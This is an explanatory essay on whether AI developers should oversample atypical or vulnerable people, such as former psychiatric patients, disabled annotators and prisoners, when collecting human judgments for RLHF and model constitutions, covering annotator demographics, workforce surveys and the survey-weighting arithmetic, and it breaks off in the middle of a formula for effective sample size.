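# Deliberately Oversampling Atypical or Vulnerable People When Eliciting Values for AI

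## What does oversampling mean here, and what are people's answers used for?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay workers to compare a model's answers, run surveys, and sometimes invite members of the public to propose rules and vote on them. Collecting people's judgments to decide how an AI system should behave is called value elicitation. A common ideal is a sample that mirrors the population. Oversampling a group means making it a larger share of the sample than it is of the population. The proposal here is to deliberately oversample people whose minds, lives or views are unusual, or who stand to suffer most when a system goes wrong.

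A developer surveying 1,000 people about how a chatbot should answer someone in distress has to decide how many of them should have lived through such distress themselves. If the developer draws American adults at random, the number depends on what counts as distress. SAMHSA (2025), the US government's agency for mental health and addiction, estimates that 23.4% of adults had a mental illness in 2024 and 5.6% had a serious one, so the sample would include about 234 people with a mental illness, 56 of them seriously ill. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 12.8 million adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, or roughly 49 in every 1,000. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people,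 but a random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two of them.

The mix of people asked matters because people with different experience stress different things. Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The users said they turned to the chatbot because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening the people around them. The experts stressed human connection. The researchers reconcile the two positions by proposing chatbots that act as a bridge to human help, but a developer who heard only one side would probably build something different. The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it left out those who had considered it and decided against it.

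Developers often ask clinicians instead. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the changes described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and twelve clinicians helped design *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots handle adolescents' mental health conversations. Unlike a patient, who has lived through one case, a clinician has seen many, but mostly among people who reach treatment. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that 50.3% of these adults received treatment, and only 26.1% of those without health insurance did.

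### How an answer reaches a model

The most familiar use of people's answers is to train a chatbot on their ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators, who are usually paid, rank several of a model's outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, where several annotators ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings by a rule such as majority vote, which is called aggregation. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any new output. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the chatbot produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the rankings directly. Either way,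 annotators' choices on a limited set of examples affect how the chatbot responds in conversations that no annotator saw.

A developer can also write principles down and have a model apply them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and its model Claude uses the version published in January 2026 to produce training data for later models, including rankings of possible responses. People contribute their judgments earlier with this method, when they draft or criticise the text. Anthropic took feedback from outside experts. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final text, while the public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

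Public deliberation can supply the principles used to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered preferences on Polis, an online platform where participants submit statements and vote on one another's, turned the result into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out that this process favours statements with broad support across different clusters of participants over statements with the most votes. Under such a rule, a request that matters only to people who have been through a psychiatric crisis will do badly unless other participants endorse it too, however heavily the organisers oversample former patients.

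Klingefjord and colleagues divide the task into eliciting values, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on that target. Oversampling changes only the first step. Choosing a training technique does not settle who should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, complain that writers on alignment often treat RLHF and constitutional methods as if they did settle it, when both are ways of building norms into a system and work equally well with norms from experts or from the affected public.

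### Who is "at the extremes"?

The phrase "people at the extremes" lumps together four groups: people with rare experiences or minds, people at high risk of harm, people in groups with little power, and people with extreme values. An atypical person is someone far from the population average in experience, cognition, circumstances or values, and a claim about atypical people means little unless it specifies which. A vulnerable person is someone more likely than others to be harmed or wronged, either as a research participant or as a user of AI. Protecting people as participants can prevent them from describing the risks they face as users. For ethical reasons, for example, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed nobody under 18 and spoke to organisers of youth charities instead.

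People with rare experiences can still have influence. In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025), Ursula Whiteside discusses what a chatbot should do for suicidal users. Whiteside has had suicidal thoughts herself, and she is also a clinical psychologist, a chief executive and a member of a university's clinical faculty. She has an audience that others with similar experience lack. Ajmani and colleagues write that people with lived experience are often discounted when technical systems are designed.

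A group can be both high-risk and common. Adolescents are one example: OpenAI's Model Spec adds safeguards for users under 18, and every adult was once in that group. Adults with a mental illness are another, numbering 61.5 million in the United States in 2024. A developer worried about either group may find plenty of members in an ordinary sample, as long as the sample is random and, for adolescents, open to minors.

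People who lack power can live ordinary lives. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave, but participants had to be able to read English, which most of the world's population cannot do. Someone who cannot read English may have average views and face no special danger from chatbots, but they could not have taken part.

Finally, people with extreme values need not have had unusual lives. A healthy and prosperous respondent might hold that a chatbot should never try to talk an adult out of suicide, or that it should call the police as soon as the subject comes up. By contrast, many people who have been through a crisis want conventional things. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (Harris, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), an advisory board of people with lived experience, writing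 with university researchers, asks for breaks in long conversations, safeguards against reinforcing suicidal plans, and links to mental health resources that users can find without asking. A developer who oversamples former patients may therefore hear few radical opinions, and recruiting for radical opinions instead may reach nobody who has been in danger.

### Recruiting, counting and deciding

Opinion pollsters routinely decide whom to recruit separately from how much each answer counts. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* gives an example. One of the centre's polls surveyed 2,254 Americans, including 291 Hispanic respondents, or 13%, compared with about 15% of the population. For the next poll, the centre wanted to study Hispanic opinion in depth, so it recruited 543 Hispanic respondents out of 2,245, or 24%. Pollsters multiply each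 answer by a weight when they combine answers, and the centre gave Hispanic respondents' answers a lower weight so that the group counted only for its true share in the national totals.

Suppose the developer with the distress question recruits 300 people who have seriously considered suicide, about six times their share of the adult population. With weights of the pollster's kind, those 300 count for about as much as the 49 whom chance would have supplied. Without weights they hold 30% of the vote. These are very different policies, and the word "oversampling" covers both. (Whether the extra recruits improve the estimates is a matter of weighting arithmetic.)

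Weighting can also do the opposite and give a small group more influence than its share. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, suggests that when text disproportionately affects a minority, developers may want to give more weight to annotators from that minority. But in that project, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. When only one person labels a comparison, there may be no answer from the minority to weight more heavily, so developers would first have to recruit annotators from that group.

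Equal weights can also hide differences in how much say each person has. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), an early RLHF paper from Anthropic, treated every comparison in its dataset as equal. At one point, roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data, so they had far more influence than slower workers.

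A study can give experience influence without selecting or weighting for it in advance. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what they would attend to in hard cases, including a request for advice about abortion, and then asked participants which of two values was the wiser guide in that case. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled those women as experts. This method is an alternative to oversampling when the relevant experience is fairly common, but it does less for rare experiences. A sample of 500 ChatGPT users would contain, on average, fewer than one person from OpenAI's 0.15%, and participants cannot choose a value that none of them has put forward. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than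 others* makes a similar point about polls, where a national sample of 1,000 is too small for reliable estimates about Muslims or Korean Americans.

Once people's answers are collected, someone decides how to use them. In the 2025 consultation, participants ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, found agreement of about 80%, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments. Its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They would have had the same discretion if every participant had been a survivor of a suicidal crisis. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. It did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

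### Extension, evidence and authority

The right choice among these depends on what the answers are for, which developers rarely say. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can play, and each leads to a different way of recruiting.

In the first, extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot look at every output and so hire people to judge as they themselves would. If an annotator disagrees with the designers, the designers have no reason not to overrule the annotator. Representativeness therefore doesn't matter. Designers should pick whoever best reproduces their judgment, and Coyne accepts that this will tend to favour people demographically similar to them. Recruiting atypical people for this job would be self-defeating, since quality control would drop them for the same disagreements that made them worth recruiting. But Coyne allows that if the designers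 want to track real harms, or the community's standards, they should select annotators who are good at that, whether or not those annotators resemble them.

The InstructGPT paper is Coyne's main example. Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Coyne reports a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also answered the contractors' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the contractors did not represent the people the models would affect.

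In the second role, annotators give designers evidence they do not already have, and a designer who ignores it is being irrational. Whom to recruit depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is what the public thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke about therapy offensive, the default is a sample in proportion to the population. Oversampling does no damage there if weights restore the proportions. If the question is what harms people, Coyne argues for diversity over proportion, because a wide range of annotators captures a wide range of harms. He draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people in a given social position may see things that outsiders miss. A reply that seems kind to 950 respondents and frightens the other 50 is not 95% safe, and the developer needs enough of the 50 to find out why. Deliberate oversampling fits most naturally under this role.

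Coyne assigns the early Anthropic paper to this role. Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and did not filter them by agreement with the researchers, which was only about 63%. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne's classification seems right, but the crowd was limited. The workers were mostly US-based, the researchers picked them for the quality and variety of their written dialogues, and about 20 of them had supplied most of the early data. Arguments from the wisdom of crowds usually rest on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority grows more reliable as voters are added. As Steingrüber and Baum note, the standard version requires that voters judge independently and that each is more likely right than wrong. A crowd whose members share a blind spot about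 psychosis or self-harm fails the second condition on those topics, where the developer most needs help.

In the third role, authority, annotators have some right to settle the matter because of who they are, whether or not their answer matches an independent standard. Coyne compares them to a miniature legislature. A lone annotator has no such right, but Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its answer. Because nobody elected these people, their claim to speak for others rests on how they were chosen, and oversampling directly weakens that claim. Weights can correct a vote afterwards, but they can't remove the extra members' influence on a discussion that has already happened. Coyne does leave room for oversampling, noting that some people think minorities should have guaranteed influence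 even when their numbers would not earn them a seat. That is an argument about fairness, and it would have to justify the extra seats without relying on the claim that minorities notice more.

Jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of authority, shows how hard that role is to fill. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published the method in 2022. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item, and the developer chooses which people or groups should decide and in what proportions. The developer can easily give a small group half the seats. But a jury whose composition the developer picks is not a random body, and by Coyne's own test its authority looks doubtful unless there is some independent reason for the proportions.

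### When the roles collide

Coyne thinks annotators could serve as evidence and authority together, as a criminal jury does. A jury has a claim on people's obedience both because it tends to find the truth and because its members are chosen at random. Extension and authority cannot combine, because selecting people for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on. Extension and evidence usually clash too, and Coyne finds traces of that clash in both of the 2022 papers. The InstructGPT team hired people who agreed with it, but also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which makes sense only if applicants know things the team does not. He also cites the Anthropic team's Slack channel for discussing hard cases, through which the researchers' views could influence the workers' judgments. This criticism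 is weaker than the first, because the Anthropic paper describes the channel as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to let workers report problems.

The conflict most relevant to oversampling is between recruitment and aggregation. A developer may recruit widely to learn about many kinds of harm, then lose the unusual answers by averaging them with the rest, which Coyne calls self-defeat. A developer may also advertise a public consultation as though participants had decided something while keeping every decision in-house, which shifts blame for bad outcomes onto people who had no control. OpenAI avoids the worst of this in its account of its 2025 exercise by disclosing that reviewers rejected some proposals. In Coyne's terms, its participants supplied evidence about public preferences rather than exercising authority.

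Coyne proposes splitting a broad question into narrower ones and putting them to different groups. The developer with 1,000 respondents could have a handful of annotators who know the house style decide whether the chatbot sounds warm or neutral, since Coyne would largely leave matters of style to the company. Whether answering a question about tall bridges endangers a user who has just lost a job is a question about harm, so the developer should seek out people who have been suicidal, together with clinicians. Reasonable people disagree about whether the chatbot should ever alert a third party against an adult user's wishes, and a randomly chosen body has the better claim to decide that. The answers may still conflict. For instance, former patients might report that the prospect of an alert would stop them from confiding in the chatbot, while the random body votes for alerts. Coyne's framework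 does not settle which should prevail, and he treats that as one more question to which a developer must assign a role.

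## Who supplies the judgments now?

A developer considering recruiting more former patients or more people with disabilities would want to know how many of them already rate its models' answers. Outsiders mostly cannot find out, and the developer may not know either, because contracting firms do much of the hiring. Some of the few public figures date from 2022. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists the demographics that OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their early projects. OpenAI had 40 contractors working on InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered questions about themselves. Most of the 19 were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Anthropic's figures cover 28 annotators, although *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 people behind the preference data that the company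 released.

Groups this small reveal little about unusual people. SAMHSA estimates that 5.6% of US adults have a serious mental illness, so a random sample of 19 would include about one such person. The figures are also out of date, because both companies replaced those models long ago.

Companies have disclosed little since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the papers, technical reports and system cards for six families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen), asking ten questions of each, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Companies generally described the form of the task, such as choosing between two answers, but wrote much less about how they picked and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the results. Chalkidis is especially critical of recent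 documents, in which companies do not disclose at all how they collected human feedback. Companies also train more and more on text generated by other models, so they may be disclosing less partly because people now do less of the work, but readers cannot tell from the documents.

A survey of public documents doesn't cover companies' private files, and some vendors may have good records of their annotators' ages and countries. But outsiders can't see those records, so if a patients' group suspects that nobody like its members rated a chatbot's answers about self-harm, it cannot check.

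### What researchers report about annotators

University researchers publish more, but mostly about the work and seldom about the people who do it. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024), by two members of the PRISM team, describes a review of 95 papers in which the feedback usually came from small groups who did not necessarily represent anyone else. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, has since measured how little papers reveal about their annotators. The researchers searched the main publications in natural language processing from 2018 to 2025 for papers that involved human annotation, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On a test set the researchers had labelled by hand, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of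 the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other.

Authors stated where they found their annotators for 90.4% of tasks, though this could be as little as the word "crowdworkers". They stated the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, gave language proficiency for only 24.0%, and mentioned training for 18.7%.

Demographic details are rarer still. Authors reported annotators' age for 7.3% of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 onwards, gender for 8.3%, country of residence for 14.7%, country of birth for 2.9% and political orientation for 0.7% (14 tasks). They reported education for 47.0%, but the auditors counted it as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, so that figure partly measures how often researchers hire specialists. These rates are an improvement on 2018 to 2021, when authors gave age or gender for about one task in a hundred.

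Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not include disability among their demographic categories, so their audit cannot show how often papers mention it. They also leave it out of the details they recommend reporting for subjective tasks, such as labelling hate speech or humour, though that list only gives examples. They do warn that calls for more demographic information should not push authors into collecting sensitive data they do not need. They add that their search probably favoured papers that emphasise their annotation, so reporting across the whole field may be worse.

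Across the tasks in the audit, the share done by crowdworkers fell from 46.7% in the earlier period to 25.0% in the later one, while the share done by people with specialist knowledge, such as doctors or linguists, rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. This shift should help with medical questions, where a wrong label is dangerous. It probably also makes the labelers' backgrounds less varied, since specialists tend to have long educations and steady jobs.

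### Surveys of the workforce

Because employers and researchers record so little, the best evidence about annotators' lives comes from surveys of the workers themselves. Two recent surveys cover the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity ran the one in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The consultancy Oxford Economics ran the other, for *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a report by Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of annotated data. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in Egypt for *Data Work in Egypt*, and WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) includes a small survey in Kenya.

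| Survey | Who ran it | Responses | How it reached workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | A union and an advocacy group | 160, April to July 2025 | Social media posts and worker networks |
| Scale AI | Oxford Economics, which wrote the questions in consultation with Scale | 914, October 2025 | Emails to a random selection of US annotators on Scale's Outlier platform |
| Raymond and colleagues | An academic research group | 639 complete, May to September 2024 | Paid tasks on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker |
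| WageIndicator | A wage-research organisation and Kenya's Data Labelers Association | 57, published June 2026 | Voluntary, with the association's help |

In the union survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, 25% relied on public assistance such as food aid or Medicaid, and 22% had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing. The median wage was $15 an hour. Workers said in interviews that illness, disability or caring duties kept them or their colleagues out of ordinary workplaces, and that rating search results or chatbot answers from home was one of the few jobs they could do. Only three of 42 respondents had an accommodation for a disability at work.

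These figures don't show what share of American annotators are disabled. Respondents chose to take part, and a union's networks are likely to reach people with complaints about pay and conditions. If the 42 people asked about accommodations are the same people who reported a disability, they would be 34% of roughly 124, which suggests that roughly 36 of the 160 respondents skipped the disability question. "Disability" also covers conditions as different as a bad back and psychosis.

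Oxford Economics found a more comfortable workforce. Among its respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share among American workers generally, and 23% had a full-time job besides annotation. The survey was emailed to people chosen at random, which is a better method than posting a link, but they all came from one company's platform, participation was voluntary, and the account of the survey's design gives no response rate. The company, whose industry the report promotes, also helped with the questions, which covered in detail how much respondents valued flexibility. The profile of the workforce covers age, gender, language, race, education and other employment, but not disability. Some respondents may have been in poor health, since nearly a third spent some of their earnings on health or medical costs, and 13% of those who valued flexible hours said they needed the time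 for their own healthcare.

Both surveys may be roughly right about the people they reached. The union's respondents worked for 28 vendors, and many rated search results for part-time wages, while Outlier recruits people with specialist knowledge for its harder projects. Someone can also have both a master's degree and a chronic illness, and annotation may suit them better than most jobs. Oxford Economics estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. If just one in twenty had a disability, that would be about 10,000 people, ten times as many as OpenAI consulted in 2025.

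Surveys in Egypt and Kenya show a different kind of hardship. Raymond and colleagues found that 83% of Egyptian respondents did data work mainly because they needed the money. They earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms, less than half the national minimum wage, although nearly half had another job. Three-quarters were men, and about as many were under 35. The figures are two years old. The work ranged from labelling images to watching videos to inflate their view counts, so some respondents may never have judged a chatbot's answer.

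WageIndicator's Kenyan respondents averaged about 27 years old. Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned what WageIndicator calculates a self-employed data worker needs to live on. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. Nine in ten worried about their future, but they were answering at an unusually bad time, because Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. With 57 responses, each person moves the percentages by almost two points.

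Most respondents in Kenya had a bachelor's degree, and 60% of those in Egypt had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), an overview by Germany's development agency, GIZ, likewise describes the world's data workers as mostly aged 20 to 35 and often university-educated, though it bases this on a 2017 study. These workers are unusually likely to be both poor and educated. People who left school early seem to be scarce in the three surveys that report education, so a developer who assumes that low-paid annotators represent poor people in general would overlook them.

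### Prisoners and refugees

Some annotators belong to groups that research-ethics rules single out for protection. *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* (Min, Euronews, 2024) describes a scheme in several Finnish prisons. Metroc, a company that sells data on building projects, needed people who read Finnish to help its language models interpret construction documents. Finnish wages made that expensive, so its founder called a contact at the prison service. Prisoners worked on special laptops for about three hours at a time, answering questions such as whether a text was about granting a building permit. One of them, who used the name Robin, started on €3 a day and later received €4.62, the same as for other prison work.

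Robin described the job as a way to pass the time and earn money, and said it gave the day some rhythm. The prison service chose to put Euronews's questions to Robin and translated the answers, so an unhappier prisoner might not have been heard. Officials defend the scheme as rehabilitation, and Tuukka Lehtiniemi, a University of Helsinki researcher who followed it, argued that strict prison rules make gross exploitation less likely. Oğuz Alyanak of the Fairwork project at Oxford replied that a closed, regulated place can also hide problems from the public.

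The most important detail for value elicitation is that the question about building permits has a correct answer, and having been in prison doesn't help anyone find it. Prisoners could say a good deal about how a chatbot should talk to someone facing a prison sentence, or to a prisoner's child, but Metroc had no use for that. Finland's scheme shows that a company can have prisoners do annotation work, but it provides no evidence about what opinions they would give if asked.

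Evidence about refugees is thinner. DAIR's *Exploited workers fueling AI*, a short statement from a research institute critical of the AI industry, describes refugees as exploited labour for AI systems and as among the people those systems harm most, but it gives no numbers. WageIndicator's account of Nairobi mentions that some of the workers who lost their jobs planned to return to their home countries, so foreigners did work there, but it does not say whether any were refugees. The available evidence does not support an estimate of refugees' share of annotation work.

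### Experience that nobody asks about

People with disabilities, or with experience of poverty and homelessness, may therefore already supply a fair number of the ratings that AI companies use, but they do so as workers following instructions. GIZ's overview describes platforms where workers must label to the client's specification, and where following it affects their pay and access to further tasks. Some annotators and content moderators must reach accuracy rates of 98% or 99%. African participants in GIZ's consultations said that workers often do not learn what a dataset is for.

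In Coyne's terms this is extension, in which annotators stand in for the designers. Suppose a rater who has been homeless sees a chatbot tell a user to "contact a local shelter", and knows from experience that the shelters are full by four in the afternoon. Under the guidelines, the rater judges whether the answer is polite, relevant and safe. The rater can follow them and approve the answer, or mark it down and risk failing a quality check, but in both cases the developer doesn't learn about the shelters.

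The American workers' testimony suggests that such losses are common, although it does not measure them. Some told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that having no way to give nuanced feedback that might improve a tool frustrated them. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In Egypt, some workers believed that hiding their qualifications improved their chances of getting work. One asked Raymond and colleagues' focus group, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?" Workers who hide an engineering degree seem even less likely to volunteer a psychiatric history.

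Some projects give raters more freedom. Anthropic's early workers largely followed their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so their experience could affect what they chose. But without a record of who had which experience, nobody could later separate the choices of, say, people who had been in a psychiatric hospital from everyone else's, and those choices would look like noise. Written reasons help more. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, annotators explained 44% of their choices, which at least gave them somewhere to mention what they knew from experience.

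A developer could start by inviting its existing annotators to say, in confidence, whether they have experience relevant to a coming project, and then pay those who volunteer to explain their judgments. This could be cheaper than recruiting new people, but workers who disclose such experience would take a risk. In the union survey, 23% said they worked as independent contractors, whom disability-rights and antidiscrimination law in the United States does not protect. A worker who discloses bipolar disorder to a vendor and then finds fewer tasks available would struggle to prove a connection. An outside body could collect the information and pass on only totals, so the developer would know how many annotators have relevant experience but not who they are.

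### Samples built for breadth

Some researchers and companies have instead recruited a wide range of people. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM in late 2023 with 1,500 adults from Prolific, an opt-in panel of people who have signed up for paid online studies. Participants answered questions about themselves, then held conversations with several of 21 language models and scored the replies. In Britain and the United States, the team recruited samples of at least 300 people to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of participants, because Prolific's most active countries would otherwise have dominated the sample.

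Those quotas are a form of oversampling by region, and they partly worked. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the whole sample was still 65% White and well educated, and everyone in it could use English. A study that tries to include everyone can also easily end up with too few people from any unusual group to analyse. PRISM had 106 participants aged 65 or over and 21 who described themselves as non-binary or third gender. When researchers invited the participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 took part, including five from the latter group.

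Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how much it matters who chooses a model. They drew random groups from the American participants, let each group pick the model it liked best, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Groups made up only of men tended to choose worse for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left participants who were not White worse off, which a single average would have hidden. The experiment compared groups by gender, ethnicity and age, but could not compare them by disability or illness because PRISM's demographic questions did not cover either.

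Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, worked on a larger scale, with two separate groups of people. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race as well. The team's public dataset, *Community Alignment*, comes from 3,603 other people, not the 15,000 surveyed. The team hired them through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. Of these, 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which the researchers deliberately avoid calling representative.

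The dataset is less dominated by English than PRISM, with 66% of its comparisons in other languages, including Hindi and Portuguese. The survey also showed that recruiting different people cannot make up for a narrow range of answers. For each prompt, participants chose among four model-generated answers, three of which the researchers had curated to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. When the team asked 21 models the same questions in English, the models' answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In an ordinary rating task, annotators choose among whatever the models produce. If a grieving user would want a religious reply and all four candidates are secular, recruiting more religious annotators will not reveal that preference.

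Companies' own consultations have been smaller. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and its partners consulted about 1,000 American adults, which left out the countries where much of the annotation workforce lives. OpenAI's 2025 consultation was about the same size and covered 19 countries, but it required English. For the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts, who can add specialist knowledge but are not a cross-section of the public. OpenAI's feedback forms for the Model Spec are open to far more people, but respondents choose themselves, and people with the time and confidence to criticise a long policy document are hardly typical users.

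### Whom these samples miss

A sample that matches the census on age and gender may not match it on anything else. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to complete a survey that week, but a panel member of the same age, gender and region can fill their place in the quota, so the sample still looks complete.

Some people cannot take part. PRISM accepted only adults, although children use chatbots and OpenAI writes separate safeguards for them. People without internet access cannot join an online panel. They may not use chatbots either, but chatbots can still affect them, for instance when a landlord or a benefits office uses one to draft a decision. People in prisons, psychiatric wards and care homes may have no device, or no permission to use it to take part, although Finnish prisoners got laptops to label construction documents for a company.

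The task itself also excludes people. PRISM participants typed prompts in English, read up to four replies at a time and rated each on a sliding scale, and the study took an average of 70 minutes. That is hard for many people with a learning disability, poor eyesight, limited use of their hands or little schooling. Some could manage with a helper, a screen reader or a few shorter sessions. Others would give up partway and be missing from a table of completed responses.

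Oversampling within a panel cannot reach people who are not on it, and weighting cannot make up for their absence, because there are no answers from them to weight. To hear from people on a locked ward, a developer would have to recruit through the hospital and pay for staff who can read the questions aloud and write down the replies.

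## When does recruiting extra people from a small group improve the results?

Recruiting extra people from a small group helps when a developer wants to know what that group thinks. Two hundred former patients can tell it a great deal about the views of former patients, but they barely improve its estimate of what the public thinks. Interviewing patients on a locked ward costs far more than emailing a survey link, so a developer should first work out what the interviews would add.

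Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, distinguish three aims of surveying a rare group: finding out how common the group is, describing its members, and estimating a population-wide figure to which only members contribute. A developer eliciting values often has other aims too, such as discovering concerns it has not thought of, or measuring how a trait like distrust of institutions relates to what people want from a chatbot.

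Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and the developer can afford 1,000 responses. Assume also that the developer can sample the group at random and that people answer independently of one another.

### Learning what the group thinks

A sample that mirrors the population would include about 20 members. Pollsters express the uncertainty in such a small number as a 95% margin of error, the distance on either side of an estimate that would take in the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a yes-or-no question the margin is

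1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who answer yes and n is the number of people asked. It is widest when opinion is evenly split. With 20 members it is then 22 percentage points, so if ten of them want a chatbot to alert a relative when a user seems suicidal, the true share could easily be 28% or 72%. With 200 members the margin falls to 7 points.

Without oversampling, the developer would need 10,000 responses to reach 200 members. Pew Research Center faced the same problem in its 2014 survey of American religion, where a proportional sample would have included about 63 people in Wyoming. It interviewed 316, which by this formula cut the margin of error from about 12 points to under 6. Each additional recruit reduces the margin by less than the one before, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Going from 200 members to 400 reduces it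 by only two points.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Suppose half of all former patients favour alerts, but the developer recruits its 200 former patients through a campaign against alerts, where only 20% favour them. Its estimate will be about 30 percentage points too low, however many campaigners it adds, and a random sample of 20 patients would probably have given a more accurate estimate. People who falsely claim to belong to the group can bias the results in a similar way.

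Matching a sample to known population figures does not reliably make it representative in other ways. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) describes how the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani tried to preserve a representative part of Italy's 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts that together closely matched the national averages for seven characteristics. However, the sample's averages for other characteristics often differed from the national ones, and the distributions matched even less well.

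### Restoring the population's proportions

A developer usually has to use the same 1,000 responses to estimate the views of the whole population as well. Suppose 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else want a certain safeguard, which comes to 31% of the population. A developer that recruits 200 members and 800 others and counts everyone equally will get an estimate of 40%.

Weights correct the error. Haziza and Beaumont's *Construction of Weights in Surveys* explains that survey organisations typically start by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of selection. In a population of a million, the group has 20,000 members. If the developer recruits 200 of them and 800 of the other 980,000 people, each group member has a 1 in 100 chance of selection and everyone else has a 1 in 1,225 chance. The weights are therefore 100 and 1,225, or 0.1 and 1.225 after dividing both by 1,000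 so that the average weight across the sample is one.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, and a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows by how much. Let wᵢ be the weight on person i's answer yᵢ, so that the weighted average is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. If everyone's answers have the same variance σ², the variance of this average is σ²Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². A simple random sample of m people gives an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

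m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

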